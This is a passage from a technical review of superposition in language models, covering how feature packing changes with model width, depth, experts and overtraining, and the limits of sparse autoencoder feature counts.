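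s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the scores shows that they use a total budget roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). A feature counts as having a Rosetta neuron if its score is above a fixed threshold. The number of such features is a fixed fraction of r₀, so it also grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

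Suppose β is 2, the total budget equals the number of neurons, and the threshold is 3. A model with 10,000 neurons then has about 50 features above the threshold, with an average score of about 200. A model with a million neurons has about 500, with an average score of about 2,000. With 100 times as many neurons, the model has only ten times as many clean features, because most of the extra budget goes to making the most important features even cleaner.

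The model's assumptions are that features outnumber neurons at every size and that the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons, so it can't be evidence that superposition persists as language models grow. The formula for r₀ doesn't contain the total number of features. As long as there are more than r₀ features, the number of Rosetta neurons grows at the same rate whether the number of features per neuron rises, falls or stays the same.

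The assumption affects only what we conclude about the other neurons. If there are more features than neurons, these neurons must share the features that have no neuron of their own. Their low selectivity fits this explanation, but it would also fit the case Shi and colleagues describe, where features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

### How the studies of neurons fit together

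The split into two groups can explain why Gurnee and colleagues saw the opposite trend from Wang and colleagues in the same Pythia models. Gurnee's team searched each model for the neurons that best detected a given feature, so they mostly found selective ones. Wang's team picked neurons at random, so most of theirs would have come from the mixed group.

As the models get larger, the best neurons improve and become more numerous, but the average neuron becomes less selective. The largest of these Pythia models has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 suggest that the number of Rosetta neurons would grow 7- to 14-fold over that range, so a random sample of 1,000 neurons from the largest model would contain about a sixth to a third as many Rosetta neurons as a sample from the smallest.

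The budget argument assumes a fixed list of features, so it doesn't account for broad features splitting into narrower ones, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest happens with words in capitals. Splitting would lower Wang and colleagues' scores even if no neuron became more mixed. If two models split the same feature differently, their neurons could also be harder to match, which would hold down the count of Rosetta neurons.

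A larger model probably has more individually interpretable neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the network. Neither trend determines how many features the model stores per dimension or how much their directions overlap. For example, if 1,000 features moved from shared neurons to their own neurons, the total number of features would stay the same.

### Models that grow in depth

The models in these studies grew in width and depth together. Liu and colleagues note that between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers seem to have focused on adding layers. The researchers expect that at those sizes, a model's processing capacity will limit its performance more than its space for representing features.

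Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total of fixed width, called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. Adding layers lets the model compute more features, but it has to pass them on through the same number of dimensions. This could raise the number of features per dimension, unless the layers also remove features that later layers don't use.

How much a model's width grows depends on how developers divide the parameters between depth and width. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew in proportion to P^0.46, where P is the number of parameters. Since P is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width, the width grows as about P^0.27. A tenfold increase in parameters would then make a model 2.9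 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide.

In the families that Liu and colleagues studied, width grew faster, at about P^0.4. Over a 1,000-fold increase in parameters, a model would become 6 times as wide at Sun and colleagues' rate and 16 times as wide at Liu and colleagues' rate. The average overlap between random feature directions would fall by the same factor. Sun and colleagues' rate comes from models far smaller than those in use, so it may not hold at larger sizes. It still shows that superposition could change differently in two models with the same parameter count.

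Sun and colleagues also measured what they call gradient superposition, which depends on how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs and how similar the responses to different changes are. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with lower loss usually had less gradient superposition when the models had 10 million parameters or more. At 1 million parameters, loss and gradient superposition were almost unrelated.

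Despite its name, gradient superposition doesn't measure how many features a model stores or how much their directions overlap. A low value can mean that a model has learned very little, rather than that it has separated its features well. In one toy experiment, a predictor that always gave the average output had no gradient superposition, because it ignored its input. With the largest dataset, this predictor also had a slightly lower loss than the trained network.

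### Models that grow by adding experts

Mixture-of-experts models can also grow by adding experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to this architecture. In this version, each expert compresses the inputs the router sends it into its own small set of dimensions and then reconstructs them.

In the main comparison, the input had 100 equally important features. One network had a single layer with 20 dimensions. The others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, so all had about the same total number of parameters. The number of features stored per dimension was highest in the undivided network and fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts tended to store only about as many features as they had dimensions. This made them easier to interpret but gave them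 a higher loss than the undivided network, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

Part of the explanation is that features in different experts can't interfere with each other. Routing may also make sharing dimensions less beneficial. A feature that appears in 1% of all inputs might appear in half of the inputs that the router sends to one expert. Within that expert, the feature is too common to share a dimension without often interfering with other features.

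Developers usually build mixtures of experts by adding experts and letting the total number of parameters grow, rather than by dividing a fixed number of dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to this in a second set of experiments, though the networks had only two or three features. They kept the width of each expert fixed, used one expert per input, and increased the number of experts. With two fairly common features and one dimension, the network without experts dropped the less important feature, while the network with two experts was much more likely to keep it. Some experts also gave features dimensions of their own. Adding experts therefore reduced both the number of unrepresented features and the sharing of dimensions.

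*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models, some with experts and some without. It trained sparse probes for 58 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and elements of LaTeX. In the models with experts, a single neuron often detected a feature nearly as well as a larger group did. Single neurons did worse in models without experts that had a similar number of active parameters.

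The difference was larger when the router used a smaller share of the experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing. Comparing two OLMo models is more informative because both have 7 billion parameters in total. The one that uses only 1 billion of them per token had more selective neurons than the one that uses all 7 billion, so total size doesn't explain the difference.

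The testing method probably exaggerates this result, however. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert for each feature, and tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They balanced the examples with and without a feature before routing, but routing could upset that balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the feature, a probe that always predicts the feature is present gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced examples. A fairer test would measure how well a neuron and its router together detect the feature in all text.

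Even if the neurons inside experts show less superposition, it could increase elsewhere in the model. In the toy model of Chaudhari and colleagues, each expert has its own dimensions, and the router receives every feature separately before the network compresses them. In a language model, the router and all the experts read from the same residual stream, and the experts write their results back to it. More experts can compute more features, which then have to share the same residual stream dimensions.

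Neither study measured how the number of features in the residual stream changes as developers add experts, but the effect could be large. The 37-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, for example, has a residual stream no wider than that of the dense model with a seventh of its parameters. If the extra parameters let it compute twice as many features, and they all stay in the stream, it would have twice as many features per dimension. The overlap between random directions would stay the same, and crosstalk would rise only if more features were active at once.

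## The same model at successive points of training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. All the checkpoints of a model have the same width and number of parameters, so comparing them shows what longer training does at a fixed size.

### Neurons that two training runs share

The Pythia models suit this comparison because every size was trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens, in steps of about 2 million tokens. Dravid and colleagues used them to check whether training time affects the number of Rosetta neurons, which are neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. At each of five sizes, they counted the matching neurons in two Pythia models with different random seeds at seven points in training. The table shows five of those points.

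| Model | Neurons | Untrained | 2B tokens | 21B | 52B | 300B | Tokens per parameter at 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 517 | 21,400 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 704 | 784 | 778 | 9,700 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 730 |

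At 20 tokens per parameter, training would have ended after 0.28 billion tokens for the 14M model and 8.2 billion for the 410M model. The actual runs were about 1,070 and 37 times as long.

The counts settled by about 50 billion tokens. After that, the count rose by 10% in the 70M model and changed by less than 1% in the others. At 50 billion tokens, the 410M model had seen about 130 tokens per parameter, which rose to 730 by the end of training, while the 14M model had already seen about 3,700. The counts therefore settled at a similar point in models with very different capacities, so it is unlikely that they stopped changing because the models had run out of capacity.

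A flat count of Rosetta neurons is evidence against the idea that an overtrained model keeps breaking up its clean neurons to make room for new features, which should lower the count, or keeps giving more features a neuron of their own, which should raise it. But the number of features per dimension could still have gone up, because in Dravid and colleagues' budget argument the number of Rosetta neurons doesn't depend on the total number of features. About 95% of the neurons in the 410M model have no match, and any number of extra features could be sharing those.

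### When features form

Following individual features through training requires a way to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once. For a given token, each latent has one activation shared by all the checkpoints, but a separate vector for each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, a long vector would only add error and raise the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The probes' errors were larger where the vectors were shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87.

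They applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after 2 billion tokens. At about that step, the directions of most features also turned sharply, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they had been. They then rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those soon after the turn.

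Before step 1,000, the models mostly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Two models trained on the same text would learn the same frequencies. This may be why Dravid and colleagues found many matching neurons in the 160M and 410M models at 2 billion tokens and far fewer later.

The turning point came at step 1,000 in both models, although by then Pythia-160M had seen 13 tokens per parameter and Pythia-6.9B only 0.3. Its timing therefore seems to depend on the number of updates and hardly at all on tokens per parameter. A model is usually considered overtrained beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Pythia-160M passes that ratio at about step 1,500, so nearly all of its feature learning happens during overtraining.

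The output layer changes most at around the same time. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the output layer's weights, covering every token's vector at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the changes were concentrated between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. By step 1,000, simple classifiers could pick out all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from Pythia-160M's token vectors. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest changes came 1% to 3% of the way through, though they didn't stand out clearly from chance. The scores measured how quickly directions grew, shrank and rotated, so a high score could go with either more or less overlap between tokens.

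They also found that the output layer lags behind the rest of the model. At step 512, a linear probe on the last hidden activations of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, yet the model itself chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. A feature can therefore exist well before it affects what a model writes. In small models that He and colleagues trained themselves, a higher learning rate for the output layer alone closed the gap sooner and barely changed the final loss. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

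### What appears late in training

Ge and colleagues found that more complex features in their crosscoders tended to reach full strength later. They had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. The correlation between this rating and the time of the feature's peak was 0.31. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect a repeated sequence, or that are active throughout one kind of text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens).

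Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied features that matter for subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders, mainly on three checkpoints at a time, for three models with about a billion parameters each, and estimated how much removing each latent would hurt performance on the task at each checkpoint.

Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features behind its answers kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the important ones included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". At 286 billion, the model relied on broader grammatical features, including one for nouns formed from verbs, like "reactions" and "performance", that had mattered little before. Similarly, OLMo-1B's accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, not far past the compute-optimal point, but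 its activations continued to change up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. New features appeared in that period, such as one for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or skills.

Training also merged features in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. At 6 billion tokens, the model often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. Later, one feature could serve several languages, and by 341 billion tokens the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more than at 55 billion. Merging reduces the number of features a model needs to store, so it works against any growth in features per dimension. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which effect is larger, because each of their crosscoders has a fixed 16,384 latents for all its checkpoints.

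### How fast features turn over

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints, in four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through each checkpoint and paired latents from successive checkpoints if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a latent with no partner at the previous checkpoint as a birth.

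Stecher and colleagues measured births by adding up the tokens on which the new latents were active. In Pythia-160M, the total was 1.29 million over the first 1,000 steps, 154,000 over the next 9,000 and 91,000 over the last 133,000. The average per step therefore fell from about 1,290 to 17 and then to 0.7. They report a slowdown of about 40-fold after the first 1% of training, but the drop in these averages is even larger. Part of the measured slowdown comes from the spacing of the checkpoints, which are up to 40,000 steps apart late in training, so a feature that appears and vanishes between two of them isn't counted.

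This study's findings conflict with those of Ge and colleagues on how long features last. Of the latents in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, Stecher and colleagues could trace 43% of those with the most varied activity to the end of training, but only 0.6% of those with the least varied activity. Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints they studied. Only 21 of those checkpoints (66%) date from step 1,000 or later, so most features that formed around then must have lasted almost to the end.

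The tools probably account for much of this. He and colleagues point out that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, so a latent in one SAE can have no match in another even if the model hasn't changed. Crosscoders avoid that problem, but they can split one feature into several latents over time. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long repeated sequences that replaced one another as training went on, and larger crosscoders used more latents for the same concept. More latents than features can therefore appear late in training.

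Stecher and colleagues also counted active latents at each checkpoint. In the first three of the four layers they examined in Pythia-160M, the total was 2,440 at step 1,000, 2,768 at step 10,000 and 2,371 at the end. The count is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because the untrained model already had 2,657 active latents. It also leaves out latents that are active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, the rare features that overtraining is most likely to add. The similar totals therefore don't establish that a model can go from 13 to 1,900 tokens per parameter without storing more features.

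In the last layer, the number of active latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. Stecher and colleagues attribute this to a fall in the layer's effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the variance of the activations is spread over. The effective rank dropped from 84 to 28 over those steps and to 13 by the end of training.

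Effective rank fell in other layers too. In one layer of Pythia-410M it went from 160 at step 10,000 to 6 at the end of training. This is probably because a few extreme activations dominate the variance, rather than because the features are confined to six dimensions, where they would have to overlap enormously. In the fifth layer of the finished Pythia-160M, the activations have an average length of 18, but the largest single coordinate is 290. Rare features contribute so little variance that they could occupy hundreds of other dimensions without affecting the effective rank. The SAE for the Pythia-410M layer with an effective rank of 6 still worked reasonably well.

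### The closest thing to a direct measurement

None of these studies followed the number of features per dimension, or the average overlap between features, in one model from the compute-optimal point to heavy overtraining. Ge and colleagues came closest by adding up, at each checkpoint, the share of a dimension that each latent takes up. They calculated the shares with a formula equivalent to the one for capacity in Scherlis and colleagues' toy model.

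In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as the model compressing its initial features to make room for new ones. By the last checkpoint, Pythia-160M had trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, well into overtraining, but Pythia-6.9B had trained on only 43.

However, the total measures how evenly the directions fill the space and is a poor measure of how many there are. A thousand or a hundred thousand evenly spread features would use all 768 dimensions. If the crosscoder's 98,304 directions were random, the formula would give 99%, so a figure of 70% means that they are more crowded together than random directions. Related features may have similar directions, or several of the crosscoder's latents may represent one feature.

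### Damage from rounding the weights

A more indirect approach is to disturb a model's weights and measure how much worse it performs. If overtraining packs more into the same weights, the same disturbance should do more harm to an overtrained model.

Quantization provides such a disturbance. To make a trained model cheaper to run, developers round its weights from 16 bits to 8, 4 or even 3. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights and measured the increase in loss. For a given number of bits, the increase was proportional to

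D^0.51 / N^0.34

where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. Training on ten times as many tokens makes the damage about 3.2 times as large, while having ten times as many parameters cuts it by 55%. At the lowest precision, the rounded version of the smallest model eventually got worse with further training, even though the original kept improving. *Scaling Laws for Precision* offers the intuition that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so errors in them cost more.

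*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports almost the same growth across the Pythia checkpoints, with damage proportional to D^0.53 up to about 206 billion tokens.

### Harder fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, since it trains a finished model further on a narrower task. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was initially better than the one at 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it was worse by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on science questions. It then did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. They found no such reversal in 7-billion-parameter models up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about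 3,000 for the smaller model.

They then trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights, the harm grew steadily with the number of training tokens. With enough noise, a longer-trained model performed worse than a shorter-trained one. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

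### Explanations other than denser packing

An increase in superposition with longer training would explain these results. A feature that shares its dimensions with many others has less room for error, because weight changes add to the existing crosstalk. But there are other explanations, and the best supported is the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training so that the weights can settle.

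*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured quantization damage along the training runs of six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One model, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens, or over 3,000 tokens per parameter. During that period, the damage from rounding to 4 bits rose quickly at first and then stayed roughly level. It rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate.

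Controlled runs gave a similar result. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and copied it at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate for each copy before rounding its weights. Rounding damaged all the copies about equally, although their training ranged from 75 to 625 tokens per parameter.

They also repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over most of the run, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. With a constant rate and a short decline at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had also found growth with a second schedule, but that one lowered the rate gradually too. Under either gradual schedule, a longer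 run spends more steps at low learning rates. The same is true of the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, so their noise experiments also can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of the schedule.

The learning rate may matter because it affects how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the total steepness over all directions was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The quantization damage followed a similar pattern.

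Longer training may also produce a few unusually large weights. Simple quantization methods space their rounding levels according to the largest value in a group of weights, so if that value doubles, the rounding errors for the others double too. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced quantization damage among models with similar loss, but less than a higher learning rate did. Large weights also can't explain why longer-trained models are more sensitive to noise, because the noise that Springer and colleagues added didn't depend on the size of the trained weights.

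Longer training could also make a model more fragile without increasing the overlap between its features. Kumar and colleagues speculate that features learned late build on earlier ones. If a feature for French legal writing depends on one for French and another for law, an error in either one also affects the French legal writing feature. A model with many such dependencies would be sensitive to small changes even if its features were perpendicular.

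Packing doesn't easily explain the effect of averaging weights. The final versions of the larger OLMo 2 models are weight averages of several copies that had finished training on different data, and rounding did less damage to the average than to any of the copies. SmolLM3's released version is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and it was also more robust to rounding than either. Averaging doesn't remove what the models have learned, so a model can apparently become less sensitive to rounding without storing fewer features.

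Damage that stays flat at a constant learning rate doesn't rule out denser packing as a cause. SmolLM3 may have filled its parameters early, so that its features were packed about as tightly at 1 trillion tokens as at 10 trillion. The loss also drops when the learning rate falls, perhaps because the model can then use faint features that larger updates had blurred. If so, part of the late jump in damage would come from these newly usable features.

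## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

If every latent corresponded to one feature, researchers could train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models of several sizes, count the latents in use and divide by each model's width to get the number of features per dimension. But this number depends heavily on the size of the SAE's dictionary (its list of latents), and nobody appears to have published such counts for a series of large models.

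### A dictionary for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. They used the TopK design, which fixes the number of active latents by keeping only the k most active for each token. Large SAEs tend to contain many dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% were dead in some of their tests, but they reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE.

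That left about 15 million latents in use, which was nearly all the SAE had. To find out what more latents would achieve, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with different numbers of latents, n, and fitted the error as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activations would give an error of 1. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so adding latents can't remove that part of the error. The table gives the formula's values, and its last two rows extrapolate well beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained.

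| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents.

If GPT-4 had a fixed number of features and each got one latent, the error should stop falling once every feature had a latent. The formula has no such point. The SAEs may have been too small to reach it, but extra latents can also reduce the error without matching any new feature. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible direction. It could then reconstruct any activations with a single active latent, but we could learn nothing about the model's features from its latents.

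### Why larger models need more latents

Gao and colleagues also compared models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents, larger models needed more total latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. These results could occur without any superposition, even though they look like evidence that larger models have more features.

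Suppose two models have widths of 1,000 and 4,000, and each stores one feature per dimension in perpendicular directions. If 3.2% of the features are active at a time, at equal strength, the smaller model has 32 active features and the larger one has 128. An SAE with one latent per feature and 32 active latents can reconstruct the smaller model's activations perfectly but explains only a quarter of the variance in the larger model's. Adding latents for common combinations of features could improve the larger model's reconstruction. Its SAE would then need more latents per dimension than the smaller model's, although neither model has any superposition.

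*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) allows a rough check of this explanation. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on a middle layer of several models, always with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions. In the four Pythia models, a few extreme activations put 82% to 96% of the variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors elsewhere. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

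Delisle and Tan therefore measured the error outside that direction, and did the same for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Their PCA used the same 64 directions for every token, so it can't benefit from superposition. PCA's error mainly reflects how widely the variance is spread over the dimensions.

| Model | Width | SAE error | PCA error | SAE error divided by PCA error |
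|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 11.6% | 33.6% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 0.34 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 22.9% | 66.0% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 28.2% | 74.5% | 0.38 |

The SAE error more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but the PCA error rises nearly as much, so most of the increase in SAE error probably comes from variance being spread over more dimensions. The Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters also fit this explanation, since both have a PCA error of 52% and an SAE error of 21%.

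The slightly higher ratio for Pythia-6.9B could reflect more superposition or less thorough SAE training. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens and 20,000 training steps for every model, although the largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the smallest. The comparison also depends on the error measure, since by total error the smallest Pythia model was the hardest to reconstruct, at 2.0% against 0.9% to 1.3% for the two largest.

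Llama-3.1-8B has the same width as Pythia-6.9B, and their SAEs had the same number of latents, but Meta trained the Llama model on far more text. The Llama SAE's error was lower, at 24.7%. If overtraining greatly increased the number of features active at once, one might expect a higher error, but the two models also differ in their data and architecture.

### Counts that follow the size of the dictionary

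In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The growing share of dead latents does not necessarily mean that the model was running out of features. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in an SAE with 16 million latents, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their own share. Templeton and colleagues also found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, even though Claude could list all of them.

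A concept's frequency largely determined whether it had its own latent. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion latents in use, and correspondingly more training text, to have an even chance of representing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens with its own latent.

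The number of latents in use therefore indicates how rare a concept the SAE can pick out, but is weak evidence of how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's training text, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because it affected what Claude learned or what the SAE learned. If it mattered because of the SAE's training, SAEs of the same size would give similar counts for a small model and a large one.

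A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. So a missing latent doesn't prove that the model lacks the feature or that the SAE has lost it.

Some researchers nevertheless treat the number of latents as a count of features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It adds up 82,525 latents from SAEs on 18 layers and concludes that the model represents at least that many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. But each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions, and a feature that persists through several layers is counted several times. The average is about 4,600 latents per layer, or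 four per dimension. That is a common size for an SAE, so the ratio may mostly reflect the dictionary size the researchers chose. Only about half of the latents matched known biological categories.

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports on SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on three layers of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. In two of the layers, 60% to 85% of the latents were in use, or 19 to 27 features per dimension if each of those latents counts as a feature. In the third, about 7,400 latents were active at a time, seven times the number of dimensions. That SAE hadn't found a sparse description of the activations, so its latents are a poor basis for counting features.

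### Weighting latents by how much they are used

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure that gives less weight to rarely used latents. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share, pᵢ. The number of effective features, F, and the measure of superposition, ψ, are then

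F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F / m

where m is the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer. The sum in the first formula is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Ten latents with equal shares give ten effective features, and uneven shares give fewer.

For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions has four latents, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Then F is 3.4 and ψ is 1.7. If we add 1,000 rare latents that together account for 1% of the activation, F rises only to 3.8. The measure would therefore largely miss rare features. But if the SAE instead splits the most active latent into two equal halves, F rises to 4.8, even though the model hasn't changed.

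Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ψ above 1 would mean superposition. This interpretation doesn't hold when the shares are uneven. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions overlap no matter how often each one occurs. If their shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, F is 1.5 and ψ is 0.74, which would wrongly imply no superposition. ψ is better understood as a measure of how evenly the model uses its features, relative to its width.

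Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, each of which squeezed 20 features into five dimensions. They estimated ψ from SAEs alone, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. In small networks trained on a logic task, they also checked whether F depended on dictionary size. F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on active latents was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising, which they attribute to splitting.

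They then applied the measure to several kinds of training. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half, with the sharpest drops in narrow networks. Other researchers had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Both results make sense if dropout causes each feature to be spread over several neurons as protection, which leaves less room for other features.

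Another experiment followed a small network learning addition modulo 53. The network first memorised the training examples and later switched abruptly to the general rule, a change called grokking. The number of effective features fell sharply at the switch. Longer training reduced superposition by this measure, but overtraining a language model probably doesn't involve a similar switch.

Bereska and colleagues also trained image classifiers on inputs altered to fool them. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones tended to lose them, especially with more categories to tell apart. This suggests that a network's response to new demands depends on its spare capacity. The results don't show how width itself affects superposition, because they give each network's change relative to its own starting count.

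Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model, Pythia-70M. In one early feedforward layer, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the paper reports only 5,600 effective features in its text and about 10,000 in a figure. With 512 dimensions, that is about 11 or 20 effective features per dimension. The count was highest in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues also found the clearest signs of superposition. Bereska and colleagues leave models with billions of parameters to future work.

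They recommend comparing networks only when the SAEs have identical settings. That is difficult for models of different widths, because F can't exceed the number of latents. If every SAE has four latents per dimension, ψ can't exceed 4, so the measure could miss real growth. If every SAE has the same number of latents, the highest possible ψ halves when the width doubles, so larger models may appear to have less superposition just because their dictionaries are smaller relative to their width.

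### Latents that split

Larger SAEs often have several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other latents were new, such as a group for earthquakes in the two larger SAEs that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Splitting doesn't always inflate the count. Claude may well distinguish eleven aspects of San Francisco, in which case the smallest SAE found too few features. But an SAE can also divide one feature into arbitrary parts, and there is no agreed test for telling the two cases apart.

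The bias that feature splitting adds to comparisons between models depends on how researchers choose dictionary sizes. They usually give larger models larger dictionaries, which produces more splitting and makes those models look more superposed than they are. If every dictionary were the same size, splitting could instead inflate the feature counts of small models, because a model with few features would leave spare latents that could split them.

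### Curved features that absorb latents

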